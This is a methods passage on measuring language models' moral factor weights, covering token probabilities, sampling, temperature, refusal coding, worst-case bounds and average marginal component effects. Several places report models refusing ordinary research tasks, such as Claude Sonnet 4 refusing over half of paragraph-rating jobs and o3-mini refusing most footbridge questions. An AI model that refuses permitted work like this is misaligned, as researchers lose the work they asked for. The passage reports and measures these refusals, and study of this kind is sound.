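First-token probabilities seem less consistent than generated answers when the format of the options changes. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of recording answers, using 32 million simulated survey responses from ten open models. They listed the options with and without letters, in both original and reversed order, and measured how often the recorded answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when required to generate one option in a fixed format. This matters for estimating factor weights, because a weight that depends on whether the options have letters is a poor measure of how a model weighs that factor. The task was to predict how particular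 people had answered political surveys, so the scores may differ for a model's own moral choices.

Asking for a label instead of a written answer can also change a model's response. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as during a natural disaster. They recorded each model's rating from 1 to 5, and also asked it for a paragraph, which a second model rated on the same scale. The two sets of ratings were similar for some models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, but far apart for Llama 3.3 70B. In a small comparison with four people on 20 scenarios, none of the models differed significantly from the people when the models gave a number, but nine of eleven did when they wrote a paragraph. Sampling the number instead of reading its probability would not have removed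 this difference, because a model can respond differently when it has to explain itself.

Sun and Zhang found something similar when they required one-word answers, which fixed the decision at the first token. GPT-4o's choices became more extreme, switching more sharply from one brand to the other as the price rose. A format that makes answers easy to record can therefore alter the weights. Researchers who want to learn how a model behaves in normal use should collect complete answers to perhaps a hundred scenarios and check that the token probabilities match them.

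### When the interface hides some or all of the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can see the probability of every token. Companies that host models often show only a few of these probabilities, and the limits change. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's interface returned probabilities for at most five tokens and Gemini's returned none, while Sun and Zhang obtained twenty from GPT-4o.

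If a label is missing from the list, the researcher has to estimate its probability. Jian and colleagues calculate r, the probability left over after adding up the probabilities of the returned tokens. If K labels are missing, each receives r/K, but never more than the probability of the least probable label that did appear. They then renormalise.

For example, suppose A has a probability of 0.970, the probabilities of the twenty returned tokens add up to 0.995, and B is not among them. The rule gives B the remaining 0.005. But a missing token cannot be more probable than the least probable token returned, so if that token has a probability of 0.0001, B has at most 0.0001 too. The difference hardly matters for an average effect, since p(A) is above 0.99 either way, but it matters a great deal for a utility weight, because the log-odds of A are 5.3 under the rule when the true value is at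 least 9.2. A researcher who plans to work with log-odds should repeat the analysis with several values for the missing labels, or use a method that does not need the log-odds of each scenario.

When no label appears on the list, Jian and colleagues give all the options equal probability. With two options, this records a 50–50 choice without evidence, which pulls every weight towards zero if it happens often. Sampling answers to those scenarios is safer.

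If the interface returns no probabilities, sampling is the only choice. *Beyond Sycophancy* drew 20 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and read token probabilities from the other models, while Samway and colleagues drew 10 where they could not read probabilities. The standard error of a share can reach 0.16 with 10 answers and 0.11 with 20. When a study mixes the two methods, this noise alone can make the sampled model look more erratic than the others.

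### Models that reason before they answer

When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its final answer can be close to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked a model to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and recorded the probability of the verdict in 279 responses. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. Another run could still reach the opposite verdict with a probability just as close to 1.

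In this situation, b is close to 0 or 1 in every run, so E[b(1 − b)] is close to zero and almost all the variance lies between runs. Reading the token probability then gives practically the same information as recording the choice. The researcher has to run the reasoning many times to estimate how often the model saves A. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimates answer probabilities this way, with the same sampling settings in every run and a separate category for answers its software cannot read.

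Some researchers make the model answer without reasoning so that they can read a useful probability. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) does this for dilemmas about honesty, but also measures the probabilities after the model has deliberated, as a separate condition. That is the right approach, because reasoning can change the average answer as well as its certainty, as it did in Takemoto's 2026 study. A weight measured without reasoning is therefore little evidence of how a product that reasons before it answers weighs the same factor.

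Reasoning makes each run expensive, so it matters how the researcher divides the runs among scenarios. With S scenarios and M runs of each, the variance of an average answer is

(V_between + V_within / M) / S,

where V_between is the variance of p(A) across scenarios and V_within is the average variance of answers to the same scenario. In the running example, when age favours A, these are about 0.176 and 0.072. With 3,000 runs of different scenarios, the standard error of the average answer is 0.009. With 100 runs of each of 30 scenarios, it is 0.077, more than eight times as large. For an average effect, it is therefore best to run each scenario once and write more scenarios. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the probability in a particular scenario is of interest, or when the researcher wants to know how much of the variation comes from the model's own randomness.

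### Temperature and excluded tokens

The share of sampled choices equals the average token probability only at temperature 1. At lower temperatures, the model picks the leading option more often than its token probability implies. Sun and Zhang saw this when they varied the temperature with Pampers priced at 31 cents. They also point out that temperature affects the words before the decision, which affect the probabilities at the decision. A probability read after text written at temperature 0.5 can therefore differ from one read after text written at temperature 1, even if both are taken from the model's original scores.

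Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens. A common rule, called top-p, keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the recommended settings for Qwen3 when it reasons are a temperature of 0.6, a limit of the 20 most probable tokens and a top-p of 0.95, applied in that order. If these settings were applied to a direct choice between A and B, the temperature would raise a label's probability from 0.86 to about 0.954. Because that exceeds 0.95, the program would exclude the other label and choose this one every time.

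In the running example, if the model's shares were token probabilities, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99 would all become 1.00, and 0.77 would become 0.88. The average effect of age would fall from about 0.09 to 0.06 even though the model was the same. When one group is both larger and lawful, age would seem to have no effect.

If the model writes the label before any other text and the program excludes no tokens from sampling, multiplying the log-odds by the temperature can undo the effect of temperature. For example, a share of 0.90 at temperature 0.7 corresponds to 0.82 at temperature 1. The correction does not work when every answer was the same.

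A temperature of 1 is needed to compare sampled answers with token probabilities, but it may not be the most relevant setting. If a hospital's software runs the model at 0.6, sampling at 0.6 directly measures how the model chooses in that software, though the study shouldn't present the results as the model's original probabilities.

### Probabilities stated in words

The researcher could also ask the model how likely it is to choose each option. This works with any interface, but the stated probabilities may not match the model's choices. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o for the percentage chance that it would buy each brand. Its stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price, but when asked to choose, it almost always bought Pampers at low prices and did so much less often at high ones. A researcher who relied on the stated probabilities would have concluded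 that price hardly mattered.

Ahnert and colleagues found that stated probabilities came closest to the distribution of answers in groups of survey respondents. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used them to compare models with national opinion, partly because token probabilities can be poorly calibrated and are not always available. Ahnert and colleagues' finding is compatible with Sun and Zhang's, because a model may describe a divided public accurately and still choose the same side every time it has to make the decision. Factor weights describe how the model decides, so stated probabilities are at most a separate measure to report beside the choices.

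### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the model reasons first and on what the interface returns.

| Model and access | What to record |
|---|---|
| Answers directly, all probabilities available | One reading per scenario in each order of the options, plus the total probability on the labels |
| Answers directly, only the top few tokens available | The same, with a range of values for missing labels and sampled answers where no label appears |
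| Writes a short opening before the label | The probability at the point of decision, averaged over several runs at temperature 1 |
| Answers directly, probabilities hidden | Sampled answers, usually one per scenario across many scenarios |
| Reasons before answering | Sampled answers with reasoning switched on, whatever the interface returns |

If a study compares several models and at least one doesn't provide token probabilities, the simplest approach is to sample from all of them at the same settings. Otherwise, a difference in how the answers were recorded could be mistaken for a difference in moral weights. If the budget is too small for this, the researcher can use both methods on one model that does provide probabilities and report how much the resulting moral weights differ.

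## Handling refusals and unusable answers

Some sampled answers give no usable choice. The model may decline to discuss the dilemma, discuss it without choosing, or produce text that the software cannot read. Many researchers drop these responses. But if the model refuses more often at one level of a factor than at another, dropping the refusals can change the factor's estimated weight or even reverse its sign.

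### Four kinds of refusal

In an outright refusal, the model declines the task, as in "I can't help with that". A company's content filter can have the same effect, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) leaves two small GPT-5 models out of its Moral Machine tests for that reason. In a hedged response, the model discusses the dilemma but doesn't choose an option. In a "neither" response, it rejects both options, for example by proposing a coin toss. An unreadable response may name both labels, use the wrong format, or break off at the length limit.

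Each kind of refusal or unusable answer needs its own code because each supports different conclusions. If a model proposes a coin toss, the researcher can count that as half a choice for A, since a coin would save A half the time. An outright refusal gives no grounds for this split. A response cut off by the length limit is a technical fault, so the researcher can raise the limit and run the scenario again. Checking which scenarios produced the cut-off responses is still useful, because a model may reason for longer about harder cases.

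A response that opens with a disclaimer and then makes a choice should be counted as an answer, with the disclaimer recorded. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about people with mental health conditions and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. In one of their two datasets, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began with a remark about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Outright refusals were more common for North Koreans. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Counting disclaimers as refusals would have hidden part of the difference in refusals.

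### Coding the responses and checking the codes

Researchers usually classify responses with text-matching rules first, then use a language model for those the rules cannot classify. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* follows this procedure and codes each response as the first action, the second action, a refusal or invalid.

Small errors in the rules for detecting refusals can change the results a lot. In their other dataset, Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't". The original search missed twenty refusals, all about North Koreans, because they contained a curly apostrophe. Llama refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the faulty search would have given a ratio of 1.15.

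Refusals are also hard to distinguish from hedging. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The model said yes in 30.3 per cent of responses and no in 20.7 per cent. Many of the others began with an apology but then discussed the dilemma at length. Outright refusals made up 13.7 per cent of all responses when Himmelreich counted these as hedging and 43.6 per cent when he counted them as refusals, with no change in the shares of yes and no.

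Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similar pattern when models stated their decisions in their own words. Two language models from different companies coded the responses and agreed on 99.3 per cent of those that both had coded. In all 159 disagreements, one coder recorded a choice and the other recorded "no clear commitment". Manual checks should therefore concentrate on responses where it is unclear whether the model committed to a choice, and should cover every level of each factor, because errors that fall mostly on one level will bias the factor's weight.

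Coders can also refuse the work or be unreliable. Samway and colleagues first tried using Claude Sonnet 4 to rate models' paragraphs about human rights, but it refused more than half the time, so they switched to GPT-4.1. Two people who rated 100 of the paragraphs on the same five-point scale agreed exactly on 56 per cent and within one point on 95 per cent. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

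Studies benefit from deciding in advance how much agreement between coders is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) registered a minimum kappa of 0.70 for coding the style of models' moral reasoning. The three coders, all language models, reached only 0.492, so he did not run the planned test and labelled the results from those codes exploratory. Sorting answers into A, B and refusal is easier, so a study of factor weights should be able to meet a stricter standard.

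### How often models refuse

In the 2023 Moral Machine study, Takemoto counted a response as valid only if it clearly chose one of the two cases, and excluded the rest. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 47,457 of 50,000 scenarios and GPT-4 to 9,502 of 10,000, about 95 per cent each. PaLM 2 answered almost every scenario. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 39,836 of 50,000, or about 80 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out. These overall rates do not show whether refusals were more common at some levels of a factor than at others. Takemoto used the same coding procedure in the 2026 study of 75 configurations.

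*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), another Moral Machine study, excludes every Llama 2 model and two Falcon models because up to 100 per cent of their responses were unusable. Dropping whole models does not bias the weights estimated for the others, but the results then describe only models that gave enough usable answers.

Refusals are now rare in many studies. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, most of the 22 models gave unusable responses less than 5 per cent of the time, and the old Llama 2 7B was the clear outlier. Huang recorded refusals in 4.3 per cent of 1.35 million trials with ten recent models.

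A low average refusal rate can hide scenarios that a model almost never answers. Most of the refusals in Huang's study came from two versions of a single dilemma about a vet. Refusals also depended on the model's settings. Two configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating questions about the vet, while another refused none. Himmelreich found that o3-mini always answered the trolley question but refused 88.5 per cent of the time on the footbridge dilemma, where saving the five means pushing someone to their death. A study of how such a model weighs personal force would lose most of its data from the condition where force is used.

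Refusal rates can also change during a study. Himmelreich repeated the trolley question nine days later with the same version of GPT-4o, and the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 49 to 69 per cent. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. If a researcher had tested one level of a factor on each date, this change would have looked like an effect of the factor. Mixing the levels throughout data collection prevents this.

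### How deletion biases a weight

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an act that saves several people but injures a bystander is permissible, and the bystander is an adult in 500 trials and a child in another 500.

| Bystander | Yes | No | Refusal | Share of yes among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Child | 250 | 50 | 200 | 0.83 |

The model refused 40 per cent of the questions about a child, perhaps because it tended not to approve, and deletion removes those trials. The average effect of an adult bystander compared with a child is then 0.80 − 0.83, or −0.03. The model may therefore seem slightly more likely to permit injuring a child only because its refusals were deleted.

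Deletion gives the right answer if, at each level, the refused trials would have produced the same share of yes as the answered ones. Other ways of filling the gap rest on different assumptions and give different results:

| Treatment of the 200 refusals | Share of yes, child | Effect of adult compared with child |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Count all as yes | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Count each as half a yes | 0.70 | +0.10 |
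| Count all as no | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Published studies use several of these rules. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals, then repeats the analysis after replacing each refusal with the item's most common answer. In the example, this would count every refusal as yes, so both results would be negative and would seem to confirm each other. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* uses a probability of 0.5 when a model gives no valid answer to a scenario in a particular format. This is harmless if such cases are rare, but if they occur mostly at one level of a factor, the substitution can create or hide an effect.

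Deleting refusals can distort the estimated effect of a factor even when the model refuses equally often whichever group that factor favours. In the running example, suppose the model refuses half the time when number and law favour different groups, and never when they agree. It then refuses 25 per cent of the time whether age favours A or B. Deletion leaves fewer answers from the cases in which age matters most to this model, so the average effect of age falls from about 0.09 to 0.06. The researcher can correct this by calculating the share of remaining answers that save A in each of the eight cases, then giving every case its original weight. This correction still assumes that, within each case, refusals are unrelated to the choice the model would have made.

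When a model chooses between two groups, A and B, its refusals often depend on what the scenario contains or on whether the factors conflict. Neither changes when the groups trade places, so comparing refusal rates when a factor favours A and when it favours B is not enough to detect these patterns.

### Reporting refusals by level and bounding the effect

The simplest remedy is to report how often the model refused at each level. In the example, the refusal rate is 0 for an adult and 0.40 for a child. Because the researcher assigned the levels at random, the difference between these rates is an average effect, and estimating it requires no assumption about the missing answers. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the results for responses that contained an answer.

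Worst-case bounds show how much the refusals could matter. At each level, let y be the share of all trials with a yes and r the share with a refusal. If the model had answered every trial, the share of yes would have been between y and y + r. The effect of an adult compared with a child is therefore between

y(adult) − [y(child) + r(child)] and [y(adult) + r(adult)] − y(child).

In the example, these limits are 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 and 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, so the effect could be negative or positive. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about −0.14 to +0.36.

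The distance between the limits is the sum of the two refusal rates, so more trials will not reduce it. If Llama 2 7B refused 20 per cent of the time at every level in Takemoto's 2023 study, each of its average effects has a range 0.40 wide. For GPT-4, with 5 per cent missing, the range is 0.10 wide. A range of that width matters little for a strong preference such as saving humans over pets, but it would obscure an effect as small as the 0.06 preference people show for keeping the car on course.

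Statisticians have long found such ranges frustrating. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran tried the idea on surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave it up because the results were so conservative, and that bounds on causal effects often include zero. Reporting a wide range is still more honest than reporting a precise estimate that depends on an untested assumption.

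A researcher can narrow the range by stating additional assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes. In the example, it may be reasonable to assume that the model would have said yes no more often on the trials it refused than on those it answered. This assumption raises the lower limit from −0.10 to −0.03. The researcher can also report when the sign of the effect would change. Here the effect is positive if fewer than 150 of the 200 refusals would have been yes, and readers can judge whether three quarters is a plausible share.

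### Treating refusal as an outcome

The bounds assume that there is an answer behind every refusal. People who skip a survey question often have an opinion, but a language model that refuses may have no settled answer. If a researcher made it choose, its choice would depend on the method used. Himmelreich argues that GPT-4o's failure to answer the trolley question is not evidence of a moral stance, though he acknowledges the objection that a refusal may reflect moral training. A researcher who wants to avoid this dispute can analyse refusal as a response in its own right rather than as a missing answer.

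One way to include refusals is a multinomial logit, a logit model with more than two outcomes, which here are yes, no and refusal. Changing the bystander from a child to an adult raises the probability of yes by 0.30 and of no by 0.10, and lowers that of refusal by 0.40. The three changes always sum to zero. The figure for yes equals the upper bound because both calculations count a refusal as something other than yes.

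The multinomial model does not remove the bias from comparisons between yes and no. With the level of the factor as the only predictor, it estimates the log-odds of yes against no as log(400/100) = 1.39 for an adult and log(250/50) = 1.61 for a child, the same as after deletion. It also assumes that the ratio of yes to no would stay the same if the language model could not refuse, which is doubtful if it refuses mainly when it would otherwise have said no. In the example, the language model never refused when the bystander was an adult, so the estimated coefficient for refusal grows without limit, a problem called separation.

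A two-part model uses one regression to predict whether the language model answers and another to predict what it chooses when it does. In the example, the language model answers every question about an adult, and 80 per cent of those answers are yes. It answers 60 per cent of the questions about a child, and 83 per cent of those answers are yes. Multiplying the two parts gives the share of yes among all trials, which for a child is 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50. The two regressions can use different predictors. This suits paired choices, where conflict between the factors may predict refusal and the advantages of each group predict the choice.

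The two-part model describes the data accurately, but the −0.03 in its second part is not a causal effect, because the answered trials differ between the levels. About 60 per cent of trials would get an answer with either bystander. In this group, the share of yes answers is 0.83 for a child, but it could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00 for an adult, because the data don't show which of the 500 answers belong to the group. The effect in this group is therefore between −0.17 and +0.17. With a language model, researchers can often reduce this uncertainty by putting every scenario to it at both levels. If the same scenarios get an answer every time, comparing only those keeps the set of scenarios fixed, though the result applies only to scenarios that the model answers.

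### Selection models

A selection model estimates how the language model would have answered in the trials it refused. It assumes that the language model has an unobserved tendency to answer in each trial and another to say yes, and that the two may be correlated. If the trials most likely to get an answer are also the most likely to get a yes, the observed answers will overstate the share of yes answers across all trials.

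Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, used the best-known version, the Heckman two-step model, on human data. The data came from an earlier survey in which 522 Korean adults said whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert at a price of their own choosing, and if so, how much they would pay. The first step was a probit regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome with a normal curve, for willingness to attend. The second was a linear regression for the amount, using only those who were willing. It included a correction called the inverse Mills ratio,

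λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where z is the score from the first regression, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the predicted probability of taking part. The ratio is large for people who took part although the model had predicted that they probably would not. Its coefficient in the second regression shows whether the unobserved tendencies are correlated. For a moral choice between two options, the researcher would replace the linear regression with another probit and estimate both equations together.

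The method needs a variable that affects whether the model answers but has no direct effect on what it chooses. In the example, the probability of answering is 1 for an adult and 0.60 for a child, so λ is 0 for an adult and 0.64 for a child. Because λ changes exactly when the bystander changes, no regression can separate their effects. Adding more factors makes λ a nonlinear function of them, but then the correction depends entirely on the assumed normal distribution. A suitable extra variable would change λ while the bystander stayed the same. It would also narrow the worst-case bounds, because the true share of yes answers would have to lie within the bounds calculated at every value of that variable.

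Such a variable is hard to find for a language model. Wording affects refusals, but it can also affect the choice. In Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o-mini said yes 7 per cent of the time when asked whether the user should push the person off the footbridge, and 92 per cent of the time when asked whether pushing was morally permissible. It never refused either question, so the whole difference was in its choices. The date of collection might work if only an external filter had changed between dates, but researchers outside the company usually cannot check that. Without a convincing variable, a selection model is best treated as one more sensitivity analysis and reported beside the bounds.

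### Methods that leave no room for refusal

Renormalising token probabilities over the permitted answers removes refusals from the results. Suppose a model gives yes a token probability of 0.50, no 0.10, and the openings of various refusals 0.40. Renormalising over yes and no raises yes to 0.83, the same result as deleting refusals from a sample. Samway and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the ratings from 1 to 5 in this way. Researchers cannot tell from the total probability on the labels whether the rest went to refusals or to other ways of writing the answer, so they also need some complete responses. Software that automatically replaces a refusal with a new response also removes it, so researchers should keep the original in the log.

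Telling the model that it must choose can produce a complete dataset, but only of forced choices. These are relevant to a car with failed brakes, which will hit someone whatever the software does, but less so to a hospital, where the software could pass the decision to a doctor. When *Act or Escalate?* let six models escalate Moral Machine dilemmas, they escalated in 68 to 100 per cent of cases. Weights estimated from forced choices would therefore describe decisions that most of these models would rarely make if they could escalate.

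The results also depend on what respondents can do instead of choosing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with a coin toss as a third option. The models rarely chose the coin toss, and did so much less often than people. Removing that option would therefore force people to pick a patient in many more cases than it would force models to. A difference between their weights could then partly reflect how people choose when they would rather leave it to chance.

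## Estimating average effects on the probability of a choice

Political scientists call the average effect of a factor the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the name Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto gave it in 2014. A researcher can estimate it by subtracting one average from another, and the result is easy to interpret. The AMCE's main weakness is that it depends on the other factors in the study as well as on how the respondent treats the factor of interest.

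### Definition

Consider one of the two options in a scenario. Let t be its level of the factor under study, and let r stand for the rest of the scenario, which includes the option's other factors and all the factors of the competing option. Write Y(t, r) for the probability that a randomly drawn respondent chooses this option. The average effect of moving from level t₀ to level t₁ is

AMCE = Σ π(r) × [Y(t₁, r) − Y(t₀, r)],

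where the sum covers every possible r, and π(r) is the probability of r in the design. For a single language model, Y(t, r) is simply the probability that the model chooses the option.

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) defines the same quantity in steps, starting with the change in one respondent's answer when one factor changes and the rest stay the same. Averaging these changes over scenarios gives an effect for that respondent, and averaging over respondents gives the AMCE. The individual changes are hard to observe in people, who would notice if the same dilemma came back with the ages swapped. A model in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier version, so a researcher can give it both versions and compare the answers.

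### What the estimate assumes

The program has to assign levels at random, so that they are unrelated to how the respondent would have answered anyway. Generated scenarios meet this condition, but annotated stories such as those in *MoCa* do not.

The answer to one scenario must also not depend on earlier scenarios. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged thirteen in a row, so Awad and colleagues showed them a short animation after each choice to help clear their minds. Nie and colleagues instead took this assumption to mean that the labelled factors in a story fully determine the response. A randomised study does not need this much stronger condition, because other influences on the answer will be equally common, on average, at each level of a factor.

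Finally, the order of the options must not affect the choice, or the design must balance the order. The Moral Machine switched the left and right pictures at random. Suppose instead that the younger group is Case 1 in 60 per cent of scenarios, and that a model picks Case 1 90 per cent of the time, whatever it contains. The model then saves the younger group 58 per cent of the time and the older group 42 per cent. The estimated age effect is 0.16, even though age has no influence on the model's choices.

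Something like this seems to have happened with Takemoto's 2023 scenarios. The program that generated them had distributed some attributes unevenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that swapping the labels changed the estimated effects, and that some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared after they balanced the attributes.

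### Calculating the effects

The simplest estimate is a difference in means, which is the average answer at level t₁ minus the average answer at level t₀. Applying it to all eight cases of the running example gives the following results.

| | Number | Age | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: share saving A when the factor favours A | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| People: share saving A when it favours B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
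| **People: average effect** | **0.42** | **0.23** | **0.15** |
| Model: share saving A when the factor favours A | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Model: share saving A when it favours B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| **Model: average effect** | **0.83** | **0.08** | **0.14** |

The effects come from shares with more decimal places, so the last digit can differ slightly from a calculation with the rounded shares.

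A linear regression can estimate all three effects at once. The researcher codes each factor as a dummy variable, which is 1 if the factor favours A and 0 if it favours B, and fits

Y = a + b₁ × number + b₂ × age + b₃ × law + error,

where Y is 1 if the respondent saves A and 0 otherwise. Y can also be a token probability. A factor with more than two levels needs a dummy for every level except one, the reference level, and each coefficient compares a level with that reference.

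In a balanced full factorial design, the coefficients equal the differences in means exactly. In a random design, chance correlations between factors make the two differ slightly. The regression is usually more precise because it removes the variation that the other factors cause. For a model like the one in the example, detecting an effect of 0.05 from sampled answers would take about 900 scenarios with the regression and about 3,100 with a difference in means. The calculation assumes one answer per scenario, because repeated answers to the same scenarios require different standard errors.

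Because the regression is linear, it can predict impossible probabilities for individual cases. If all three factors favour A, it predicts a probability of 1.02 that the model will save A. The average effects are still correct, because the regression is used here only to calculate averages and doesn't have to describe how the model decides.

### Why the model's age effect is small

The model's average age effect of 0.08, about a third of people's, may understate the weight it gives to age, because number already determines its choice in most cases. When number and law both favour A, the model saves A at least 97 per cent of the time, so changing the ages can add only 0.02 to that probability. When number and law favour different groups, the same change adds 0.15.

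In a balanced full factorial design with two-level factors, the squares of the average effects cannot add up to more than 1. The sum is 0.25 for people and about 0.71 for the model, with number alone contributing 0.68 of the model's total. If number always decided the choice, its effect would be 1 and every other factor's effect would be zero, even if the model relied heavily on those factors whenever the groups were the same size. A small average effect therefore shows that a factor rarely changes the outcome in this set of scenarios. That could be because the model gives the factor little weight or because another factor is so strong that it usually decides the choice.

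### Forbidden combinations, ratings and interactions

When a design excludes some combinations of levels, the sum in the definition covers only the values of r that can occur with both t₁ and t₀. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* notes that such restrictions change both the meaning of the effect and the estimator. In the earlier example of children who never cross unlawfully, a regression with dummies for both age and law gives the correct effect of 20 percentage points, while a simple difference in means gives 25.

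This works because both ages occur in only one group. Suppose the study also has crossings without signals, which are as common as lawful crossings. The age effect is 0.40 without signals and 0.20 at lawful crossings, so the average is 0.30. If half the pedestrians at lawful crossings are children but only a tenth of those at crossings without signals are, the regression gives about 0.25, because it puts more weight on the group with the more even mix of ages. To avoid this, the researcher can add the product of the age and crossing dummies, which lets the age effect differ between the two kinds of crossing, and then average the two effects, weighting each by the probability of that kind of crossing in the design.

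The same estimators work for ratings, but the effects are in points on the rating scale and are not comparable with effects on choices, even after rescaling. For example, if a model always rates saving the larger group 0.9 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, the effect of number is 0.9 points, or 15 per cent of the scale's length. If the same model always saves the larger group in a choice task, the effect of number on the probability of a choice is 1.

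A researcher measures an interaction by subtracting a factor's average effect in one situation from its average effect in another. For example, *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) subtracts the effect of a political candidate's income among less prominent candidates from its effect among prominent ones. In the running example, age has a smaller effect when number and law agree than when they conflict. The difference is 0.08 for people and 0.13 for the model.

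Interactions can also hide a factor completely. A model might favour the young among pedestrians and the old among passengers, with the two effects cancelling out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that even a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that the average effect is weak. Its example is an immigration experiment in which the average effects suggested little difference between countries of origin. It proposes testing whether a factor matters in any combination with the others, and *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) offers a measure of how much it matters. Neither method gives the direction of an effect, so they are best used alongside average effects.

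### Marginal means

A marginal mean is the average answer at one level of a factor, ignoring the other factors. In the running example, people's marginal means are 0.62 for the younger group and 0.38 for the older. The average effect is the difference between two marginal means, as the formulas in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) show.

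Marginal means are particularly useful for comparing groups of respondents on a factor with more than two levels. An average effect is always relative to a reference level, and the choice of reference can reverse the comparison. In this invented study, each age is equally common:

| Share of appearances in which the respondent saves the character | Child | Adult | Elderly person |
|---|---|---|---|
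| People | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

People and the model save adults equally often. But with the elderly as the reference, the effect of being an adult is 0.25 for people and 0.15 for the model, so people seem to favour adults more. With children as the reference, the effect is −0.10 for people and 0 for the model, so the model seems to favour adults more. Marginal means avoid this problem because they do not need a reference level.

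Marginal means have a drawback when used to compare ratings. If a model rates everything one point higher than people do, its marginal means will all be one point higher than theirs, even if every factor has the same effect on its ratings as on theirs. Average effects give the better comparison in that case.

### The other factors in the design

The average effect of a factor depends on how often the levels of the other factors occur, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai's reanalysis showed. Comparisons between people and models therefore depend on this too. In the running example, people's age effect is about ten times the model's when number and law agree, but less than twice the model's when they conflict. A claim like "the model gives age a third of the weight people do" is therefore true only for a particular mix of scenarios.

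The average effect also depends on how often the two options share a level. In the running example, one group is always younger than the other. If the program drew each group's age independently, the two groups would be the same age in half the pairs, and age could not affect those choices. People's average effect of age would fall from 0.23 to about 0.12, even though they would treat every difference in age exactly as before.

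Political conjoint studies usually draw the options independently, so both can have the same level of a factor, while the Moral Machine sets the two levels of a character factor against each other. This is probably one reason why the Moral Machine's effects look so much larger than the typical effect in political studies. Hung and colleagues cite a median of 0.05 for political studies, from Schuessler and Freitag's analysis of 15 highly cited forced-choice experiments. A researcher comparing average effects from the two kinds of study should first calculate both from pairs that differ on the factor.

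### Direction and intensity

An average effect also combines how many respondents favour a level with how strongly they favour it. Abramson and colleagues (2022), whom Hung and colleagues cite among the critics of the AMCE, showed that an average effect can be positive for a level most respondents dislike.

Suppose 40 of 100 people always save the younger group. The other 60 prefer to save the older group, but consider age only when number and law conflict, which is half the time. The age effect is +1 for each of the 40 and −0.5 for each of the 60, so the average is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10. The study would report a preference for the young, even though 60 of the 100 people would save the older group if the two groups differed only in age.

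Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, writing with Kirk Bansak, replied that the AMCE is still the right quantity for many questions about elections, because it measures how a candidate's attribute changes the expected share of the vote. By the same reasoning, the +0.10 correctly describes the 100 people's combined decisions, since they would save the younger group in 55 per cent of the scenarios. The disagreement is mostly about which question to ask. The AMCE is suitable for predicting how often a group would be saved, but a claim that most people prefer to save the young needs other evidence, such as choices between groups that differ only in age.

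This ambiguity is a particular problem for the human averages that models are compared with. There is some evidence that the Moral Machine averages do not hide large groups with opposite preferences. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) divided the respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and culture, and all nine average effects were positive in every subgroup. However, the effects for each subgroup are also averages over people who may disagree.

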